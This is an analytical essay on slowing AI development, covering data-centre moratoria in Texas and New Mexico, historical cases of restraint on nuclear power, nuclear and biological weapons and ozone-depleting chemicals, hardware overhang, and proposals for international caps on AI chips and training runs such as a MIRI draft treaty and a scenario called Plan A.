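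These figures include many projects that nobody would build even without the pauses. In August ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 GW, about five times the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid. Some developers ask for a connection in several places and intend to use only one. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from its first group study.

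Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) tries to count only what developers would really have built, and forecasts 121 GW of new American capacity from 2027 to 2030. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a new moratorium in Texas when she takes office in January. Rystad Energy forecasts that the moratorium would delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the total, if it lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. Another year of pauses would delay more than 10 GW. The country would then have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, and most of the missing capacity would open by the end of 2030.

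The forecast is low because only 16% of the capacity that Rystad Energy expects still needs approval. Slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028, much more than the pauses do. Other counts support this view, although they disagree about the totals. Thomas puts the capacity already under construction at 56.7 GW. Dabbs, in *The election's data center glitch*, quotes an investor who cites a count of 86 GW and thinks this is enough to keep builders busy through 2028.

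A reduction from 177 GW to 170 GW would slow AI progress only slightly. Losing the same 4% of their computing power would set AI companies back about five days if effective compute grew 15x a year, or two weeks if it grew 3x. The setback could be larger if the delayed sites were meant for the biggest training runs, and smaller if companies put the same chips elsewhere.

Local bans have had even less effect, by one count. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW due to open in 2027. Many of the bans are brief, such as the 90-day ban that Denton, Texas, approved in December to give officials time to write new rules.

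A count of delayed projects leaves out those that developers withdraw or never propose. In Prosper, Texas, a developer withdrew its plans in September, hours before the council was due to discuss them, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. The company may build somewhere else, in which case the town has changed the location of some computing power but not the amount. So far, the evidence mostly points to postponed projects, with few clear cases of cancellation.

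New charges for grid connections may last longer than the pauses. Virginia will require data centres that sign contracts from January to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. Rystad Energy expects such rules to affect mainly speculative projects. If so, they will greatly shorten the queues but have little effect on how many data centres companies build.

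The Texas audit also showed that a government can collect information that most developers won't make public. ERCOT's survey had more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects answered it on a confidential basis. When ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, only six agreed, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Some of the others objected to disclosing their exact location.

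### Voters and governments

Support for state moratoria grew quickly. When four New Mexico legislators proposed one in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day in office, and lawmakers were discussing an 18-month pause. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that even Nathan Small, an early backer of a huge data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle in the state, had come to support the idea. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors, worries that such late converts will weaken the rules that follow.

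Few of the politicians who won in November want to stop data centres permanently. Most of the successful candidates for governor campaigned on making data centres pay for their share of the grid, according to Rystad Energy, and those who promised moratoria generally said they would last until new rules were ready. In Texas and Ohio, Republican legislators will have to agree to those rules. An executive order can also end easily. Abbott's permit pause in Texas lasted eight weeks, and the state then issued a permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

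A CBS News exit poll at the midterm elections found that large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community. Most Republicans were opposed too, though they mostly voted for Republican candidates. Most voters polled also thought AI would do more harm than good, and these voters tended to oppose local data centres, which suggests that the opposition is partly about AI itself. But someone can object to a data centre nearby and still want AI research to go ahead in another state, so the poll is weak evidence of support for slowing AI. It is even weaker evidence that voters would accept the downsides of slowing AI, such as slower economic growth or a smaller lead over China.

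The federal government has refused to slow AI. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company could comply fully while training models as fast as before.

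Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither limits chips or training, but they could still become important because governments face the same difficulty as Anthropic did in February. The US government is unlikely to hold back its own companies for long without some assurance that China is doing the same, and the two countries would have to negotiate that assurance, possibly through these talks.

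## Technologies that were slowed or stopped in the past

Governments have negotiated limits on dangerous technologies, and some of those limits have lasted for decades. People disagree about whether these cases are a useful guide to AI. Sceptics argue that restraint has succeeded only where the technology had little value or had a substitute.

### The argument that technology cannot be held back

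One careful version of the argument is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom reasons that a society that neglects one line of research still improves its instruments and general understanding, so eventually it reaches the neglected capability by another route, or the direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

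The conjecture allows for policy to affect when a technology arrives and whether it is used. It gives no dates, and Bostrom accepts that funding decisions can bring some capabilities forward. He also points out that having a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture could still be true if a government delayed advanced AI by thirty years, so it is no reason to think such a delay is impossible.

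Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, makes a much stronger claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever anyone decides. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Barnett at MIRI who catalogued algorithmic innovations.)

Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous invention as part of their evidence. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. If inventions usually arrive soon after they become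 possible, stopping one inventor achieves little, because someone else will soon invent the same thing.

Countries would have to cooperate to stop all the inventors at once, and Barnett and colleagues think competition prevents such cooperation whenever a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They accept that countries have limited nuclear power, but they say this was possible only because coal, gas and dams could do nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery failed, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues expect that attempts to prevent AI will also fail, because AI would give countries an advantage in almost every kind of work.

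They concede, however, that a ban can delay a technology, so they are defending the middle version of the claim, that policy can slow progress but never halt it. Their GPT-4 example even supports restricting hardware, because it implies that developers were waiting for computing power. By that reasoning, a five-year delay in computing power would have delayed GPT-4 by about five years.

### Replies to the argument

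Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replies in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people pass up valuable technologies all the time. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Neglect can also delay a technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. This delay suggests that economic incentives are weaker than the inevitability argument assumes.

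Grace also questions whether competition forces everyone to build. In a simple arms race between two players, building a weapon costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything, which costs both players 10 units. The expected results for one player become:

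| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player refrains | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, but this conclusion depends on invented numbers. If p is the probability of destruction, a player who builds alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20p, which is negative only when p is above 45%. Grace cites a survey in which the typical AI researcher put the risk of human extinction at 5% to 10%. At that level, both players would build.

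But extinction counts as no worse than defeat in this game. If extinction were more than 17 times as bad, a 5% risk would make building alone a mistake. A player who expects the other to build should still build unless the risk is above 90%. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable, but only if each side is confident that the other has stopped.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, looks for cases where states held back from technologies with strategic value. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that scatter radioactive dust, and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but never built, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some governments held back because of treaties, public pressure or fear of accidents, and others because they ran out of money or had bureaucratic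 feuds. Maas concludes that states have shown more restraint than they would have if they had acted purely out of self-interest. He does not think this makes restraint easy for AI. Restraint was more likely in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing during that time, whereas AI companies can sell each new model.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that nobody could prove Mechanize wrong, because it can judge whether a technology's advantage was decisive by whether people developed it. The objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues name a condition that someone could in principle check beforehand, a quick and overwhelming advantage, but they apply it to cases whose outcome they already know. Drago also notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never used them for transport. This is a good reason to doubt that every society follows the same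 path, but it is weak evidence about whether a society can deliberately refuse something it wants.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes technologies that people dropped because they were useless or too expensive, which are not evidence of deliberate restraint.

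Nuclear power partly fits this definition. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission planned for a thousand American nuclear plants by 2000, according to *The axis of US decline*. In 2000 the country had about a hundred reactors. Governments slowed construction mainly through licensing and safety rules, and American regulators issued no new construction permits between 1978 and 2012. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan halted all plans for new reactors and Germany began closing its existing ones. CNAS (2025) notes that Germany shut all 17 and came to depend more on Russian fossil fuels. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year through such choices.

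Nuclear power slowed for economic reasons as well as safety concerns. American utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. The slowdown also varied by country. France built most of its reactors in the years when American orders had nearly stopped, and China is building many now. Worldwide, nuclear power has stagnated, generating about as much electricity as it did in the mid-2000s.

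Nuclear weapons are a harder test because no other weapon is as powerful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Five countries had tested a bomb by 1964, and five more have built one since, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Maas reports that states started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

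The main legal instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and placed the civilian nuclear programmes of states without the bomb under international inspection. Exporters also restricted sales of nuclear equipment, and the United States protected some allies and put pressure on others. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. These measures had serious failures. India, which never joined the treaty, made its 1974 bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

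Barnett and colleagues see the history of nuclear weapons as evidence that restraint fails when a technology is powerful enough. But their argument implies that countries able to build nuclear weapons will do so, and Germany, Japan, Sweden and South Korea have not. For some of these countries, American protection partly replaced the need for their own weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for limiting how many countries have a technology than for stopping its development, because it let the existing nuclear powers keep and improve their weapons. American export controls on AI chips similarly aim to limit which countries have the technology.

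### Biological weapons and the ozone layer

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned such weapons for every state that joined, but it did not provide for inspectors.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly violated it. In the 1970s it set up a secret weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

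The treaty may still have discouraged other countries, but it probably had little effect on the United States. Nixon acted before the treaty, and he gave up little because biological weapons were slow and unpredictable and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth having, and they could hide the work because a weapons laboratory looks much like a medical one.

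Limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked much better. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set falling limits on production, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and later added a fund to help poorer countries switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Production of the chemicals the protocol covers has fallen by about 99%.

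The protocol deliberately restricted a profitable product, though the largest producers could sell the replacements. It was also violated, in a way that resembles the Soviet violation. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists noticed because they measure the gas directly in the atmosphere, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years of the discovery. The Soviet programme had lasted almost two decades, largely because no equivalent measurement existed.

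### Supersonic airliners and human cloning

Supersonic passenger flight is a weaker example of restraint than it first appears. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land because of the noise. The British-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

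The American ban on supersonic flight over land closed valuable routes to Concorde, such as New York to Los Angeles. But Concorde also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary large jet, and the British and French governments had paid to develop it. It would probably have remained a luxury even without the ban. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, which may provide a better test. If supersonic airliners remain rare once they can fly over land, cost was probably the main obstacle.

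Human cloning has remained off limits for longer than many people expected. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban. There is still no credible report of a cloned child. Many countries also forbid germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace finds it notable that very different countries adopted similar rules without a formal agreement.

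Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample, but they argue that a country would wait decades for any competitive benefit, so we can learn little from one generation of restraint. That seems right. Attempts to clone animals also mostly fail, and nearly all prospective parents have better options. These cases are decent evidence that social norms can stop a technology with modest, distant benefits, but not that norms would stop one whose benefits arrived within months.

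### How AI compares

AI can be compared with these cases on the features that made restraint easier or harder. Some ratings are matters of judgment.

| Technology | Producers | Ease of detection | Military value | Private profit | Substitutes | Public fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Few | High | Low | Moderate | Other power plants | High |
| Nuclear weapons | A few states | Moderate | Very high | Low | Alliances, in part | High |
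| Biological weapons | A few states | Low | Disputed | Low | Other weapons | High |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Dozens of firms | High | Low | High | Good | High |
| Supersonic airliners | Very few | Very high | Low | Poor | Ordinary jets | Moderate |
| Cloning and germline editing | Many possible laboratories | Low | Low | Low so far | Other fertility treatment | High |
| Advanced AI | Few developers, very few chip makers | High for large data centres, low for research | Very high | Very high | Weaker AI | Growing |

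None of the earlier technologies combined great military value with great private profit. States that gave up nuclear weapons did not have to overrule companies that were profiting heavily from them, and the makers of CFCs could sell substitutes. Governments that restricted AI would face opposition from both military leaders and investors, so the inevitability argument is stronger for AI than for most of the technologies usually cited as counterexamples.

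Chips and large data centres are easier to control than algorithms, because a small team can work on algorithms in secret, as it can with germs. The historical record is therefore more encouraging for limits on hardware than for limits on research.

Whether AI has a substitute depends on what a government forbids. A total ban would leave companies with nothing comparable, but under a limit on larger models they could still improve and sell products based on existing ones, which would reduce the cost of complying. The military would still worry about a rival that cheated.

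Timing may matter as well. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop it from spreading, because a country that copies an existing technology already knows that it works and what it is good for. The nuclear treaty had to stop the spread of a weapon that five countries already had. A limit on AI could still come before the most dangerous systems exist.

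Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is one example of early restraint. It is not explicitly illegal, but opposition from scientists and activists has held it back. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most of that value would come in the future and go to the world as a whole, so no single company has lost a profitable business.

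### What the examples say about frequency

The Montreal Protocol shows that a technology can be slowed. But predicting whether an attempt to slow AI would succeed requires knowing how often such attempts succeed, and a list of examples can't provide that.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because abandoned technologies are easy to forget. The hydrogen bomb is well known, for example, but few people remember the American project to place half a billion copper needles in orbit for radio communication. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Maas counts about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many need further investigation.

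Researchers looking for cases of restraint can also count too many. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. Even 160 confirmed cases would be weak evidence without a count of the times people tried to stop a technology and failed. Barnett and colleagues also choose their examples, so their list of failures has the same weakness.

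Nuclear weapons come closest to giving a real success rate for stopping a technology, because historians know roughly how many countries tried to build them. If ten of 31 to 38 programmes produced a bomb, between two thirds and three quarters did not. But the same treaty and the same two superpowers influenced most of these programmes, so they were hardly independent trials, and the figure is a poor estimate of the odds of stopping a different technology.

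### Hardware overhang

Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because they expect progress to jump when it ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the concern with a hypothetical five-year ban on improving AI. If chips kept getting better during the ban, developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and capabilities might jump back to their old trend. At the recent 49% annual gain in price-performance, the same budget would buy about seven times as much computing power after five years. This unused potential is called a hardware overhang. A sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, because safety researchers would have less time to study each generation of models.

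AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in several hundred graphs of other technologies, drawn from 135 entries in a database of costs and production and 21 case studies from its earlier work on sudden technological progress. The pattern was a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. To count as overhang, the pause had to have a cause outside the technology, and the recovery had to come from better inputs, such as better engines for cars.

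Only the land speed record came close. It rose steadily until 1939, when industry turned to war production, and then made little progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. The record climbed very fast for two years but stalled again just short of the old trend. The capacity of optical cables fits the expected pattern better, but its growth paused for a technical reason, since the next generation of cables needed three advances at once.

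The researcher also considered bans that governments later reversed. The obvious example is the American prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but the researcher could not find comparable production costs from before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

These results are weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. A technology can catch up only if something external interrupted its progress and then stopped interfering, and AI Impacts does not say how many of the graphs include such an interruption. Suppose there were five. Even if one in four interruptions were normally followed by a full catch-up, there would be about a 24% chance that none of the five were. The search also depended on one person's reading of the graphs, many of which had no clear trend.

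AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang might be rare. A ban drives away investors and discourages students from entering the field, and both may be slow to return. Governments also seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms, and scientists complied voluntarily. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year. Regulators later relaxed some of these, but the field has had rules ever since.

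The evidence on how long policies last is less one-sided. AI Impacts cites a study that found about 40% of policies that narrowly won state referendums were still in force a century later. That is a long time for policies that barely passed, but most had ended by then.

The most important difference between AI and the land speed record may be how much each affects demand for its inputs. Racing cars were a negligible market for jet engines, so a pause in racing had no effect on engine makers. AI companies buy most advanced AI chips, so a ban that reduced their purchases would probably slow chip development too. Hard disks are a partial precedent, because their prices did not quickly return to the old trend after the 2011 floods.

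The risk would be greater if governments paused only the training of new models. Companies would keep buying chips to run their existing models, and could use those chips for training once the pause ended. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps, which would also give researchers time to study each generation of models before the next arrived.

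## What a cap on chips and training runs would require

No government has ever taken part in a worldwide cap on AI chips or training runs, but several groups have planned in detail how one could work. A careful plan is evidence that the technical problems can be solved, but much weaker evidence that governments would accept it, keep to it for years, or catch a country that cheated.

### Chip factories as a point of control

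The idea of slowing AI through chip factories is older than the current boom. In 2012 the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could delay brain emulation, which means running a copied human brain on a computer and would need enormous computing power. Nearly all electronics depend on a few chip factories, which gives regulators a point of control. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty had made chips with the old 130 nm process, but only five made them at 22 or 20 nm.

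The main reason for this concentration is cost. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. TSMC later planned one for more than $26 billion, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Chip makers also rely on public money. New York State reportedly paid $1 billion towards the first stage of a GlobalFoundries factory that cost at least $4.6 billion. Governments could therefore slow progress by withdrawing subsidies or regulating a few sites.

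Companies might respond by building many small factories in places without such rules. Gwern replied that small factories would make much more expensive chips, because the cost per chip falls steeply with volume, and that this would itself slow progress.

Gwern suggested that the cost of a leading chip factory might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, but costs have risen more slowly, and Bajarin estimates that a large 2 nm factory costs $28 billion to $30 billion. The industry has stayed concentrated, however, which matters more for Gwern's argument. A bigger weakness is that Gwern's plan would have raised the price of every kind of processor, including those in cheap devices for poor countries. Gwern wrote only about whether the plan was feasible and did not claim that its benefits would justify the harm.

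Later proposals mostly target AI chips, which have an even narrower supply chain. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, an institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development. It puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. AI chips are also easy to recognise by their large memory and matrix circuits, so inspectors could count them in a factory that also makes phone chips.

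These shares describe the supply chain that serves the United States and its allies. A cap would also have to cover China's own chip industry, even though its output is still small.

Scher and colleagues claim that AI chips remain concentrated after they are sold, with relatively few facilities holding the vast majority. They cite *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on more than 500 systems and found that the largest now have over 100,000 chips and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. The claim is plausible, but these data support it only weakly. They cover only 10% to 20% of existing capacity and leave out any system with less than 1% of the computing power of the leading one at the time. They are therefore little help in estimating how many chips sit in small clusters, which would be the hardest to find.

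### Members and limits under the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead the treaty, because neither could stop AI alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

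The two would be the first members of an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus. A technical body under the council would inspect chips, approve training runs and propose changes to the limits. Other states would join for access to chips, or under pressure from sanctions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign. It could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

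The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval, using only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the limit allows, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models, since many are already public, but nobody could train them much further. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. They chose a low figure partly because better methods would make any fixed limit less effective, which is also why the agreement restricts research.

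For a training run between the two main limits, a developer would have to give the technical body its code and supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. This would make it hard for either country to cheat in a declared facility, but it would also let each delay the other's companies for commercial reasons. The technical body could exempt some work from the limits, such as work on self-driving cars or medicine.

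### Finding the chips

The limits on training would be hard to enforce if anyone could own a large cluster in secret, so the agreement requires owners to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than a hobbyist would spend, but one rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers is well above the limit. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, with inspectors inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

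Countries would start with the easiest sources of information, such as compulsory declarations and the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Inspectors could compare the two and visit sites where they don't match. Satellites can detect the heat and power lines of large data centres. For smaller clusters, governments would depend more on interviews, whistleblowers and offers to buy chips. The data centre survey in Texas suggests that declarations can work, since 95% of the projects answered it. But those developers wanted permission to connect to the grid, whereas the owner of a hidden cluster would have an incentive not to declare it.

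Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach their limits, assuming that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed. The same assumptions give the time needed to match Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's compute | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
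|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | Challenging |

The agreement could probably not prevent every violation. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could exceed the legal limit on training in four months, but the resulting model would be weaker than many already in use unless much better methods had appeared in the meantime. Matching the largest training runs of 2025 within two years would take close to 10,000 chips, and intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size. The wide gap between the legal limit and the leading models makes small violations less dangerous, though the gap would shrink as methods improved.

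The draft's timetable looks optimistic. It gives countries 120 days to find all their covered clusters and bring them under inspection, but Scher and colleagues' own schedule for the search allows until the second year to find the smallest ones. Chinese authorities would also have to trace smuggled chips, probably without reliable sales records.

### Monitoring new chips and chip use

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory, through packaging and assembly, to a declared data centre. A factory that did not allow this would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally trade chips with each other, but they would need the council's consent to sell chipmaking machines, because a country could buy the machines, build a chip industry and then leave the agreement. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year.

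Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are, because the same chip can run an old model or train a new one. They could measure electricity use and network traffic, install cameras, and rerun samples of the operator's declared work. One simple physical measure is to connect the chips with slow cables. This would make large training runs impractical, because training with the methods of 2025 requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

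Better tools would be built into the chips and report how the chips were being used. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop tools that could resist a determined government. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site. Permanent inspection has precedents. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. But nuclear inspectors mostly account for physical material, while AI inspectors would have to interpret computations that the owner wants to keep private.

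This part of the plan also assumes that existing models are safe to run. If an existing model could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to check what people used it for, which is much harder than detecting a training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a problem. AI systems have since done a growing share of the coding at AI companies, so the assumption is weaker now.

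### Enforcement and withdrawal

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation and then for an inspection. The suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, a blocked inspection would arouse suspicion, and both countries could still rely on their own intelligence agencies, but the right to inspect would be weakest in the two countries where it matters most.

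Penalties would begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft allows states to use cyberattacks or military force against AI hardware, and other members would be asked not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly would deter violations and make abuse less likely. The threat would be credible against a small country, but much less credible against either of the two nuclear powers that would run the agreement.

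A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. No earlier treaty that Scher and colleagues describe sets such a strict condition for leaving. They acknowledge that after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

Of the five levels of intervention, the agreement's caps and inspections fall under level 4, an international compute cap with inspected chips. The agreement as a whole reaches level 5 because it also bans designing more efficient AI chips and restricts research on algorithms.

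### Plan A: progress under inspection

Some people who want similar inspections would use them to control the speed of AI progress and later pause it. The main example is Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group says it is recommending the plan, not predicting it.

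Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models there, up to a capability limit that rises for everyone at the same time. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the limit at about the level of the most brilliant humans, then spend years using systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

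Even under these limits, the scenario has economic output growing about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on a podcast episode about Plan A. Governments hold each country to one doubling a year through cap-and-trade, limiting total computing power and letting countries trade permits to use it. Plan A would therefore not slow hardware much in its early years. It would mainly determine where the chips go and who can see how they are used.

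Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. But at the end of 2025, that 1.5% would still have been about 28,000 H100-equivalents for China and 240,000 for the United States. If each country could use its hidden chips as a single cluster, China could match Grok 4's training compute in about seven months and the United States in less than four weeks.

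The plan's safety therefore depends on the legal projects staying far ahead of any secret one. The legal projects would have vastly more computing power, and the plan steers progress towards methods that need it. But the estimate of more than a decade could be badly wrong if someone found a much more efficient method.

Plan A is a level 4 measure, like the MIRI caps. It would allow far more AI progress than those caps, but a high limit requires almost as much coercion and international agreement as a low one.

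### Restricting the supply of chips

A simpler approach is to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues consider this as a fallback in case inspectors could not track new chips. Inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that nobody was making AI chips, but they would not have to follow millions of chips around the world.

A production ban would quickly end growth in the world's stock of AI computing power. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales have, about 60% of it at any time is less than a year old. But owners of existing chips could still train very large models until the chips wore out or became obsolete, which typically takes a few years. A production ban without a limit on training runs would therefore do little to prevent a dangerous model in the near future.

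Governments could go further and dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but much less time if it could take over a data centre of working chips. They decided against dismantling because it would also end the safe uses of AI, and because they think inspectors could monitor the chips well enough. A worldwide ban on chip production would be a level 5 measure, as would Gwern's proposal if governments used it to stop the development of better chips.

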